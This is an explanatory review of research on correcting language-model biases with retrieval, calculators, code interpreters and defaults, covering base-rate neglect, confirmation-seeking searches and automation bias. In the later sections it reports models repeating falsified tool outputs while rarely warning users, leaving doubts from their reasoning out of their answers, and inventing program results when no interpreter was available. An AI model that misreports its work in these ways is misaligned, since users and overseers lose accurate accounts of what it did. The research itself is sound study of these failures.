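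The most encouraging result came from choosing the starting information carefully. These games began with six numbers visible. In one version all six were random. In another, three were random and three were those that a mathematical model of how people decide when looking and thinking take effort predicted would raise a person's earnings most. People's average rose from 162.7 points to 174.5. With the same help, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 176.5 and o3-mini 180.2, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku also improved. The remaining models stayed well below people. What helps people may therefore be a useful starting point for some models, but designers have to test each one.

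All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be more selective about which defaults they follow, as Jhang's results suggest, but an adviser's recommendation still swayed them. A shopping agent will encounter many recommendations, most of them written by sellers. Developers could instruct the agent to ignore labels such as "most popular", but software that deletes the labels before the agent reads the page would be more dependable, because the agent would never see them. The software might also delete a useful label.

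## Retrieving facts and base rates

Retrieval adds information to what a model reads, such as a news report or the share of new businesses that fail. The model, or a program around it, writes a query. A search system then ranks documents, either by the words they share with the query or by similarity of meaning. The top documents, or passages from them, go into the model's input, and the model weighs them against each other and against what it learned in training.

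Retrieval can correct an error caused by a missing fact. If the model already had the fact but gave it too little weight, it may underweight the retrieved copy too. Under Soll and colleagues' definition, retrieving the failure rate of new firms can count as debiasing, because that rate probably appeared many times in the model's training data, whereas retrieving yesterday's interest-rate decision does not, because that fact is new to the model.

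### A forecast about a new venture

Soll and colleagues describe a man whose relative offers him a stake in an e-commerce business. The offer reminds him of famous companies that started in a garage. He doesn't think of similar projects that failed, because he never heard of them, and he overlooks how rarely such ventures succeed.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user describes a business that already has paying customers and asks a model whether it will succeed. The model searches and finds that 20% of comparable ventures succeed, which is odds of 1 to 4. If having paying customers is twice as common among ventures that succeed as among those that fail, the odds double to 2 to 4, or a 33% chance of success.

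The model could instead have compared the business with all new firms, of which perhaps 50% succeed. The same evidence would then raise the estimate to 67%. Both comparison classes are defensible, and choosing between them changes the answer more than the evidence does. The base rate also depends on how "success" is defined, because more firms survive for five years than repay their investors.

The wording of the query also matters. A search for online shops that began in a garage will mostly return famous survivors, a problem that searching for failure rates avoids. Even a neutral query may return too many successes, since failed firms probably leave fewer pages. The model may also read the 20% figure and still answer 70% because the founder's story is exciting. That answer would be right only if the evidence were about nine times as common among successful ventures as among failures.

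### Queries that repeat the user's guess

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether a user's wrong guess changes how models search. They invented 200 questions, such as who wrote a fictional set of tables, and gave each question its own small collection of documents. In each collection, three documents with firsthand records gave the right answer, three later ones gave a wrong answer, and the rest were irrelevant. The models could search or open a document eight times in total. In one condition, the user only asked the question. In another, she also suggested that wrong answer, said she wasn't sure, and asked the model to check.

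Three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Six other models lost between 15 and 44 percentage points. (Xiao and Yu left out a tenth model because too many of its responses were missing.) They then added an instruction to search explicitly for evidence against the leading hypothesis, and tried it on six of the models:

| Model | Runs that found a document naming the right author, without guess | The same, with wrong guess | Effect of wrong guess on accuracy | Effect of added instruction on accuracy |
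|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 20.5% | −43.5 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% | 34.5% | −42.0 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 75.5% | 66.0% | −34.0 | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.5% | 75.0% | −21.5 | −10.5 |
| GLM-5 | 75.5% | 75.3% | −21.2 | +30.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 75.5% | 75.5% | +1.0 | −1.0 |

The two GPT models went wrong mainly when writing search queries. Luna included the wrong author's name in 14% of its queries when the user made no guess and in 79% when she did. Sol did so in 15% and 68%. The search system ranked documents by shared words, so queries with the wrong name mostly returned documents that supported the user's guess.

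This doesn't prove that the models were seeking confirmation. Anyone asked to check whether a certain person wrote a book would naturally search for that person's name, and a search engine that ranks by meaning might have returned evidence for both sides. The models may also have been deferring to the user. When Xiao and Yu asked them to state their own hypothesis instead, no model became detectably less accurate, but a guess about fictional people would rarely have matched the wrong author.

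MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5, by contrast, found documents naming the right author as often as before, so their losses in accuracy came mostly from how they used the evidence. MiniMax gave the wrong author in 45% of the runs in which it had opened a document naming the right one. The added instruction made it open such documents more often, yet its accuracy fell. With the same instruction, GLM-5 hardly changed what it opened but became much more accurate, so an instruction about searching must have changed how it weighed the evidence. These tests of the instruction were exploratory, and a developer couldn't have predicted from them whether it would make the next model more or less accurate.

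In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested confirmation-seeking when no user had stated an opinion. They adapted a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "each number goes up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 hears that it fits and learns little. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake, because it breaks the guessed rule but fits the real one, which was any increasing numbers.

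All eleven model configurations that Jhaveri and colleagues tested proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that didn't. A fitting triple can still refute a guess if the true rule is narrower, but the rules here were mostly broad. Two prompts borrowed from research on people, one to think in opposites and one to track two complementary rules, raised the average success rate from 42% to about 56% in the six configurations that reasoned at length first. In the other five, the opposites prompt raised success from 19% to 25%, and the two-rule prompt lowered it to 13%.

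Jhaveri and colleagues also fine-tuned models to behave as they did under these prompts. The trained models did better on a different kind of rule-finding task and at correcting their own mathematical mistakes. This training fixes the habit that produces one-sided queries by changing the model's weights, but the researchers didn't test the trained models on document searches.

### Which results the model uses

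The order of search results can also bias the answer. In another part of their study, Xiao and Yu gave models a first page of results with one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document, then swapped the right-answer and wrong-answer documents. In nine models, putting the wrong-answer document first raised the share of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points. When they instead put the full text of all the relevant documents into the prompt, order detectably affected only one model, by 7.5 points.

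These choices were hard because three documents supported one side and two supported the other, and the models had only three tool calls. Many models often declined to choose. The two conditions also differed in ways other than order. Still, the results suggest an easy change to the environment: have software open all the top results and give the model their full text.

Earlier searches can also influence later ones. Xiao and Yu started some runs with a record of ten searches along a dead end. Qwen3-Next then found the productive line of search in 23.5% of runs, compared with 87% after an equally long record of irrelevant searches. Seven other models showed smaller effects, from about 4 to 17 points. With no earlier record, all nine models found the productive line in every run. Software could therefore probably avoid the problem by starting a new search without the old record.

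### When a passage contradicts the model's memory

Early research suggested that models often kept to memorised facts when retrieved text contradicted them, as in a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues cited in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026). By 2024 the opposite problem was more prominent. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou altered facts in retrieved text and found that models replaced their own correct answers with the false ones more than 60% of the time. Models did this less often when the false value was very implausible, and more often when they were unsure of their own answer.

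How a text presents a false claim affects whether a model repeats it. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) tested models on facts such as capital cities and book authors. When a coherent paragraph supported the false answer, models "almost inevitably" gave it. Deferring to the passage helps when a model's memory is out of date, but it also leads the model to repeat the passage's errors.

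*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes stating in advance how far to trust the text and weighing that against the model's confidence in its own answer, rather than always favoring memory or always favoring the text. Suppose a model is 90% likely to be right from memory and a source is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If they disagree, the chance that only memory is right is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the chance that only the source is right is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The model should keep its own answer, which is more than twice as likely to be right. If the source is right 98% of the time, the figures are 0.018 and 0.098, and the model should use the source's answer.

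A retrieved base rate is different because it seldom directly contradicts the model's answer. Even if only 20% of ventures succeed, this one might, so a model can accept the figure without using it in its prediction. When Jhang changed only the base rate, from 1% to 10% to 30%, frontier models still came close to the right answers. But those questions stated the base rate plainly beside two other numbers. The task is harder when a model finds the rate in one document and an exciting story in five others.

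### Whether search improves forecasts

Forecasting provides the clearest tests of retrieval because researchers can give one model the same questions with and without search. They usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

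Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked eight recent models 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026, letting them read only what had appeared before that date. Search improved the accuracy of all eight. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score fell from about 0.21 to 0.17. On questions that had a betting market, the leading models were about as accurate as the market price. Models that read more pages tended to improve more. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one page per question and improved relatively little.

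Most of this gain probably came from learning recent news rather than from debiasing. But in the successful cases that Wang and colleagues traced, the models used published evidence, such as a central bank's split vote, in place of a trend they had extrapolated when they couldn't search. A retrieved fact can therefore offset extrapolation bias in a particular forecast, although the model will extrapolate again without such a fact.

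Wang and colleagues also counted the questions on which search moved the models' average Brier score across 0.25, the score of a constant 50% forecast. The average went from worse than 0.25 to better on 41 questions and from better to worse on 11. On another 76, it was worse than 0.25 with or without search. Some models gave more weight to a specific rumour than to a newer official statement. In another form of the comparison-class problem, others applied a correct fact to the wrong case, such as one coin's production schedule to a question about another coin.

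*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that retrieval can cause base-rate neglect. It tested nine open models, all now old, on 216 questions from a betting site, with and without an archive of Reddit posts. Retrieval improved the Brier score of eight models, but it worsened forecasts on entertainment questions, nearly all of which asked whether a certain song would top the Billboard chart that week. Most songs never do, and without retrieval the models stayed near that base rate and were usually right. With retrieval, they found posts from excited fans and counted the excitement as evidence that the song would reach the top. Across eight models, the number of entertainment forecasts that retrieval changed from right to wrong exceeded the number it corrected by 31.

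Wang and colleagues point out that the *Hindcast* questions favour retrieval, because Ye and colleagues kept only those where the archive strongly supported the outcome that later occurred. The improvement in eight of nine models may therefore not carry over to ordinary questions. The harm retrieval did in entertainment is more striking because it occurred despite this selection.

Search doesn't help every model. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had models predict scores on AI benchmarks. With search, GPT-5's error fell slightly, from 14.7 to 14.0, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 19.6 to 20.8. An audit found that about 70% of the papers behind the questions could be identified through GPT-5's built-in web search. This meant the model could look up answers instead of forecasting them, so the researchers replaced the built-in search with a restricted one.

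### Asking for a base rate or supplying it

Telling a model to think about base rates is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't help much. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 additions to a plain prompt on four models from 2024, using 100 questions. Asking first for the historical frequency of similar events improved the Brier score by 0.011, which could be due to chance given how many prompts they tried. A prompt to use Bayesian reasoning worsened the score by 0.03. The models had to produce the base rates from memory, so the test is weak evidence about how much accurate base rates would help.

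A model that searches for the base rate gets a real figure, but it still chooses the comparison class and writes the query. Under a stricter procedure, a program would classify the venture, fetch the success rate from a fixed table and put it in the prompt every time, so the user's enthusiasm couldn't affect the wording of the query. However, the developer would have to choose the classes in advance, and many questions, such as whether two particular countries will sign a treaty, have no obvious class.

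A compromise is to decide which inputs the forecast needs before searching. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) had GPT-5.4 build a simple quantitative model of each event and then search for the model's inputs. This took 11.7 searches per event, compared with 23.9 when GPT-5.4 searched freely and built the model afterwards. The starting probability had a Brier score of 0.080 instead of 0.088. With only 37 events, the difference in accuracy could easily be luck, but the reduction in searches is large.

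A developer can also keep the outside number away from the model and let a program combine the two. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, did this with 4,974 questions for which a market, a crowd or a statistical model had already supplied a probability. With one language model, the rule is:

combined forecast = outside forecast + λ × (model's forecast − outside forecast)

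If the market forecast is 70%, the model's forecast is 55% and the model's weight, λ, is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. The program estimates λ from questions whose outcomes are already known. The best language model alone had a Brier score about 25% worse than the outside forecast, yet combining the outside forecast with four such models improved it by 3.35%. When the models received the outside forecast before answering, the improvement they could contribute fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072.

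Most of these outside forecasts contained more information than a simple base rate, and the models had no search. But the result favours having a program limit the final adjustment, the step where the Billboard forecasts went wrong. This approach requires a record of similar questions with known outcomes, which someone with a single question about a relative's business won't have. None of these studies compared a program that always supplies a base rate with letting the same model search freely, a comparison that would settle which to use.

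### Logging and prescribing searches

The strongest argument for retrieval despite these failures is that a developer can see and change most of the process. Wang and colleagues logged every page, so they could trace an error to an old rumour or a misapplied fact. A log of Luna's queries would show that most of them contained the user's guess. A program could then remove the guess before searching, run the same query for every candidate answer, or always add a search for the failure rate. An auditor can check whether these searches took place, but it is harder to check whether a model used an association stored in its weights.

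The log doesn't record how much weight the model gave to what it read. A developer can measure this by running the question again with a different base rate, as Jhang did. If the forecast for the venture hardly changes when the success rate goes from 20% to 50%, the model is neglecting the base rate. To correct this, the developer still has to train the model or let a program make the adjustment.

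An auditor can also see from a log that the model used all new firms as its comparison class instead of online shops, but needs some other reason to prefer one to the other. Sometimes everything available before the event is wrong. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, the published box-office forecasts all overestimated a film's opening, and the models that searched found that consensus and repeated it.

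## What is lost by relying on external aids

A calculator or a search can give a model the right answer without showing why it is right. This hardly matters in the positive-test example, where anyone with the three inputs and Bayes' rule can check the 9.2%, but it matters more when a model writes its own program to explore a problem and treats what the program finds as proof.

### Answers without proof

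Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this failure tool-induced myopia. They tested for it on competition mathematics problems that Python helps with but can't fully solve. GPT-5 picked out 1,679 such problems from four collections, and they tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without a Python interpreter.

One problem is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash did some algebra, then used a program to try every pairing for each starting number up to a limit. Gemini correctly identified the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6, and wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

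The model had the right search but lacked the short argument needed to make it a proof. If the set starts at n, two of the products add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), and the third is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). The first expression minus the second is (n − 6)(n + 3), which is positive whenever n is above 6. No set starting above 6 can therefore work, so checking the first six starting numbers settles the question.

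Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared the models' reasoning only where the final answer was correct. GPT-5 chose the better of two solutions by the same model, one written with access to Python and one without. It also counted how many steps of a reference solution each one lacked.

| Model | Correct, no Python | Correct, Python | Comparisons the Python solution won | Steps missing, no Python | Steps missing, Python |
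|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% | 45.7% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% | 48.1% | 49.9% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% | 45.5% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% | 40.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% | 50.9% | 52.8% |

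On average, Python raised accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%, but also raised the share of missing steps from 46.2% to 48.8%. Scores from a smaller model trained to grade mathematical steps fell from 76.7% to 71.1%. With Python, nearly all the models made fewer arithmetic errors but more errors of logic, assumption and strategy.

The trade-off is less clear than these averages suggest. The two models that gained the most accuracy from Python, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, were also the only ones whose Python solutions GPT-5 preferred. Yet Claude's score from the step grader fell from 77.9% to 57.8% with Python. A missing step isn't always a fault, since a solution can take a different valid route from the reference. If the researchers graded each version on the problems it solved, the Python versions were also graded on harder problems, which could explain some of the extra missing steps.

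Reasoning also got worse as the number of tool calls rose, though harder problems probably lead to more calls. Two of the researchers then read 70 solutions that the automatic measures had marked as most suspect, and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. This result supports the measures but is a poor guide to how common the failure is in ordinary solutions.

Two remedies were tried on GPT-4.1. The first was a sentence in the prompt telling the model to treat code and its results only as helpful hints and to derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5 rated these solutions better than the ordinary Python solutions in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, almost back to the level without Python. The second was further training on pairs of solutions with the same results, in which the better solution reasoned and the worse one relied on the code. GPT-5 rated the trained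 model's solutions better in 58.2% of comparisons, and accuracy was 27.6%. Changing the model's weights therefore reduced this side effect of an external aid more successfully than changing the prompt, but the step grader's score for the trained model was still below that of the model without Python.

A program can also hide a sign that the reasoning is wrong. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, describe a counting problem on which a Qwen3 model got 2420/32, or 75.625. A count can't be a fraction, so the model should have rechecked its assumptions. Instead it wrote a program that used the same assumptions. The program rounded down without warning, and the model answered 75 instead of the correct 88.

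### Framing, measuring and interpreting

Someone must decide what to calculate and then interpret the result. When the model does both without aid, its bias can affect both steps.

Suppose a share closed at 100 yesterday, opened at 100 today, touched 110 and closed at 101. It rose by 1% from close to close, or by 10% from the opening price to the day's high. A calculator will compute either figure correctly, so a model that leans toward the user's optimism could report the 10% without any error in the arithmetic. Under the grading instructions in *HyperTool* (2026), an agent fails if it substitutes one measure for another without justification, or if it computes several versions of a measure and reports only the one that supports its preferred conclusion. The instructions don't show how often models do these things, but a developer could use similar ones to find out.

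Models can struggle to interpret a tool's output. *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis* (2026) gave models the output of music-analysis tools and asked, for example, whether a piece had moved to a major or a minor key. All the models were nearly perfect when the output stated the answer, but accuracy fell by up to 43 points when they had to work it out from measurements in one elementary step.

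A designer could respond by making the tool output more of the conclusion. The Bayes calculator could print "about 1 in 11 people with this result have the condition" instead of 0.092. But the music study also found that models followed a stated conclusion when it was wrong. A model is less likely to catch the tool's mistakes when the tool supplies more of the interpretation.

Changing the model's weights could in principle correct these steps too. But the best evidence for such generalization is still the transfer from flights to shopping in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, and neither task required the model to choose a measure or explain a statistic.

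### A two-by-two test

When a model uses a tool, its score reflects both the model's ability and the tool's. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examined agents that call tools to work with images. When these agents called a tool, the most common outcome was a correct answer to a question they could already get right without one. Their scores with tools would therefore be a poor measure of what the tools contributed or of how well the models would do alone.

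A developer can separate the two by testing the original and the fine-tuned weights, each with and without the aid, on the same questions. For the positive test, the measure could be how far the average answer exceeds the correct one. Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Original weights, without and with the aid | How much bias the aid removes by itself |
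| Original and fine-tuned weights, both without the aid | Whether training reduced the unaided bias |
| Original and fine-tuned weights, both with the aid | What training adds for users who have the aid |
| Fine-tuned weights, without and with the aid | Whether the aid is still worth having after training |

If the aid removes much less bias after training than before, training and the aid were correcting the same errors. If it removes more, training probably taught the model to use the aid better.

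Cheng and colleagues report enough to fill in such a table for accuracy, though not for bias. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to use Python and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems:

| Weights | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| Fine-tuned only on solutions that use code | 34.1% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuned on solutions with and without code | 49.0% | 53.0% |
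| After the full training, including reinforcement learning | 58.5% | 71.3% |

A developer who tested the second version only with Python would have seen a 3-point gain but missed a 20-point loss in unaided accuracy. Someone who tested only the original model would have concluded that Python was useless, because that model almost never called it and did slightly worse with it available. A larger Qwen3 model lost 8 points just from being offered Python, which it never called.

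How a tester removes the aid affects the result. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to zoom in on parts of an image and tested them repeatedly during training, with and without the zoom tool. Describing the tool but blocking its use lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for one model and 13.0 points for the other, compared with not mentioning the tool. A test of unaided bias should therefore remove the tool's description as well. Otherwise it will measure how the model performs when it has been told about a tool it can't use.

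Over 70% of the change Ma and colleagues measured during training also appeared without the zoom tool. The models mostly became better at the task itself and less likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one by zooming. They improved little at using the tool to answer questions they still got wrong without it. If Ma and colleagues had reported only the scores with the tool, much of this progress would have looked like better tool use.

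*PRIOR* (2026) uses a similar design, asking each trained model 6,431 questions with tools on and off. A test of debiasing needs questions where the bias changes the answer, because even a model with severe base-rate neglect would do well on cases where illness and health are equally likely.

### Whether using tools erodes skill

Teachers have long worried that pupils who use calculators won't learn arithmetic. Hembree and Dessart combined 79 studies in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (1986). Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average pupils often improved them. The exception was fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills.

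In Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies, pupils taught with calculators did better on tests that allowed them. Results were mixed on tests that didn't, but Ellington found no sign that calculators had hindered the development of skills. The fear that calculators erode arithmetic skills therefore has limited support, at least where teachers keep teaching those skills.

Using a calculator or writing a shopping list is cognitive offloading, which means using the body or surroundings to reduce mental work. Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) reviews evidence that offloading helps while the aid is available, but that people may remember less of what they have stored elsewhere.

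Calling a calculator doesn't change a deployed model's weights, so the model can't lose skill in this way, but it doesn't learn from the calls either. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) let a model solve one step of a task by running code, then told it that it couldn't run any more code. The working program and its output were still in the model's context, but they helped little with the next step.

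Like people, a model can come to depend on tools when a developer trains it further and rewards it for using them. The clearest case of harm is the drop from 54.3% to 34.1% reported by Cheng and colleagues. Their model had learned to write code and read the output. Without an interpreter, it still wrote programs in its reasoning and made up the results. In 44% of attempts it ran out of space before finishing. Adding solutions without code to the training examples recovered most of the loss. After the full training, average accuracy without Python on five sets of problems was 61.7%, compared with 58.2% for the original model, although it fell slightly on one set.

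Other experiments found little or no loss. Ma and colleagues also trained their two models without the zoom tool. When tested without the tool, these versions scored 64.4% and 67.8%, while the versions trained to use it scored 63.6% and 68.1%. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), an agent that used image tools early in training and later abandoned them finished with a small lead of 1.1 points over one that never had them.

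Developers can also train models not to use tools needlessly. In *AdaTIR*, Fang and Sun (2026) penalised correct solutions for each tool call, but only on problems that the model often solved. On grade-school mathematics, their 7-billion-parameter model's tool calls fell from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem, while its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. When they refused all its tool calls on AIME 2024, it scored 4.8 points higher than a model trained without the penalty. They take this as evidence that the model had absorbed the reasoning. Ma and colleagues' result suggests another possible cause, since a model that has been offered a tool may do badly when its calls are blocked. Hiding the tool from both models would distinguish between the two explanations.

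*Adaptive Tool Generation with Models as Tools and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a "massive performance drop" in a trained agent when its tools were switched off. This shows that the agent relied on its tools, but not that it lost any skill in training. To show a loss, the researchers would need to compare the agent's score without tools to the original model's score without tools.

All of this evidence concerns accuracy, mostly in mathematics and image tasks. A model trained to send probability questions to a calculator might become worse or better at judging informal ones. Testing this would require the full two-by-two design on problems that provoke base-rate neglect.

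### Trusting a faulty aid

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong, or to overlook a problem because the aid didn't flag it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. People with a reliable but imperfect aid missed events that it failed to report, and followed its wrong advice even when their other instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

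Current models make a similar mistake. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a code interpreter, then secretly altered the numbers it returned. They multiplied each number by between 0.5 and 2, and reversed its sign in half of the problems. The models gave the altered number as their answer 35.5% of the time. Even on problems they solved correctly without the interpreter, they adopted the wrong number 33.5% of the time.

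GPT-5.4-mini solved 93.1% of the problems unaided, yet gave the false result on about half of those. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the false result on 7.1%, and Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, on 4.7%. Yang and colleagues tested four larger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) only with altered search results, and each adopted roughly half of the false answers.

Six of the models abandoned a correct answer in 0.2% of cases when the same false numbers were presented as information from the user, compared with 39.4% when the numbers came from the interpreter. The two conditions differed in other ways, but models seem to defer more to the tool than to the number itself.

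Across the search and arithmetic tests, the models warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that contained false content. Yet when two Qwen models gave the false number in the arithmetic tests, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in about nine out of ten runs, and in most of those runs it also mentioned the correct number.

Neither instructions nor training helped much. Telling six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced their adoption of false numbers from 40.2% to 30.4%, and of false search results from 75.4% to 70.0%. Training three models to prefer answers that did not adopt false search results reduced adoption by 1.1 to 4.7 percentage points. Other training methods helped less consistently, and some made the problem worse.

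An error in a shared aid also recurs in every case that relies on it. If the table that supplies the prevalence says 5% instead of 1%, the calculator will show a risk of about 34% for every patient with a positive result, when the correct figure is 9.2%. Doctors working independently would make different mistakes, and some would be right. Replacing the table with the model's own memory wouldn't necessarily help, because every copy of a model has the same weights, and an error in them can recur in the same way. The table's error is at least identical each time, and one edit corrects it for everyone.

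### Control and running costs

Whoever writes the table, formula or default has some control over every decision that depends on it. The designer's competence and motives therefore matter for models as they do for people, and they matter more the more readily a model accepts nudges.

Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that anyone who can alter an external aid can largely determine the model's answer. In one test, a model answered questions about a long document after receiving a reading report from a second model. When the researchers put a false claim in the report, the first model repeated it 94.7% of the time. Warning labels gave little protection. In the search test, models adopted 70.3% of false answers from results labelled low-reliability and 74.9% of those from results labelled high-reliability.

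Whoever chooses a model's training examples can influence its decisions, as can whoever controls its environment. But control over the environment can be divided among more parties. A hospital might depend on one company for the model, another for the calculator and a third for the disease rates, and any of them could introduce an error or favor its own interests.

External aids also have running costs, which a correction to the weights may avoid. Checking both orders of a pair doubles the number of queries, and Akinfaderin and Diallo's logic system makes six model calls for each syllogism. If an aid adds a tenth of a cent to each answer and training would cost $300, training becomes cheaper after 300,000 answers, provided it works as well as the aid and the developer doesn't replace the model first.

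The number of tool calls is a poor guide to how many tokens a model uses. Cheng and colleagues trained the same model on examples from two different teachers. One version made 29.3 short calls per problem and wrote about 37,000 tokens, while the other made 1.2 calls, usually with long programs, and wrote about 68,000. Their finished models also wrote shorter answers with Python than without it, because a few lines of code replaced pages of arithmetic. A tool can therefore save tokens on a long calculation and waste them on an easy one, which is a good reason to train models to skip needless calls.

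The model also has to wait for the result of each call. The wait is negligible for a Bayes' rule calculation, but it can be noticeable for a forecast that needs a dozen searches, and more so for a procedure that makes a model answer, criticise itself and answer again.

### What external aids offer in return

If a hospital finds an outdated figure in its prevalence table, it can correct it the same day and rerun the affected cases. A model that had learned the old figure in training would need new examples, another round of fine-tuning and another test for side effects.

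An aid is also easy to remove. If the calculator does harm, the developer can disconnect it and have the original model back. Some weight-level fixes can be undone too, such as a LoRA addition that is kept separate. But the developer has to switch off the whole addition, including whatever it did well, while a scaffold lets them remove a single faulty step.

Of the advantages of external aids, ease of inspection is the easiest to exaggerate. A log of tool calls doesn't prove that the results determined the answer, as the late Python calls in Su and colleagues' study showed. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same pattern in an agent rewarded only for accuracy, which often answered before using its image tools. The problem doesn't arise when software takes the final number directly from the calculator.

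When the model has to write the answer itself, its recorded reasoning may include doubts that the answer leaves out. Software could search the reasoning for such doubts and send those cases to a person. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test, this would have caught most of the false answers from the two Qwen models but few from GPT-5.4-mini, whose reasoning summaries mentioned a conflict in only 4.1% of the runs where it adopted a false number.
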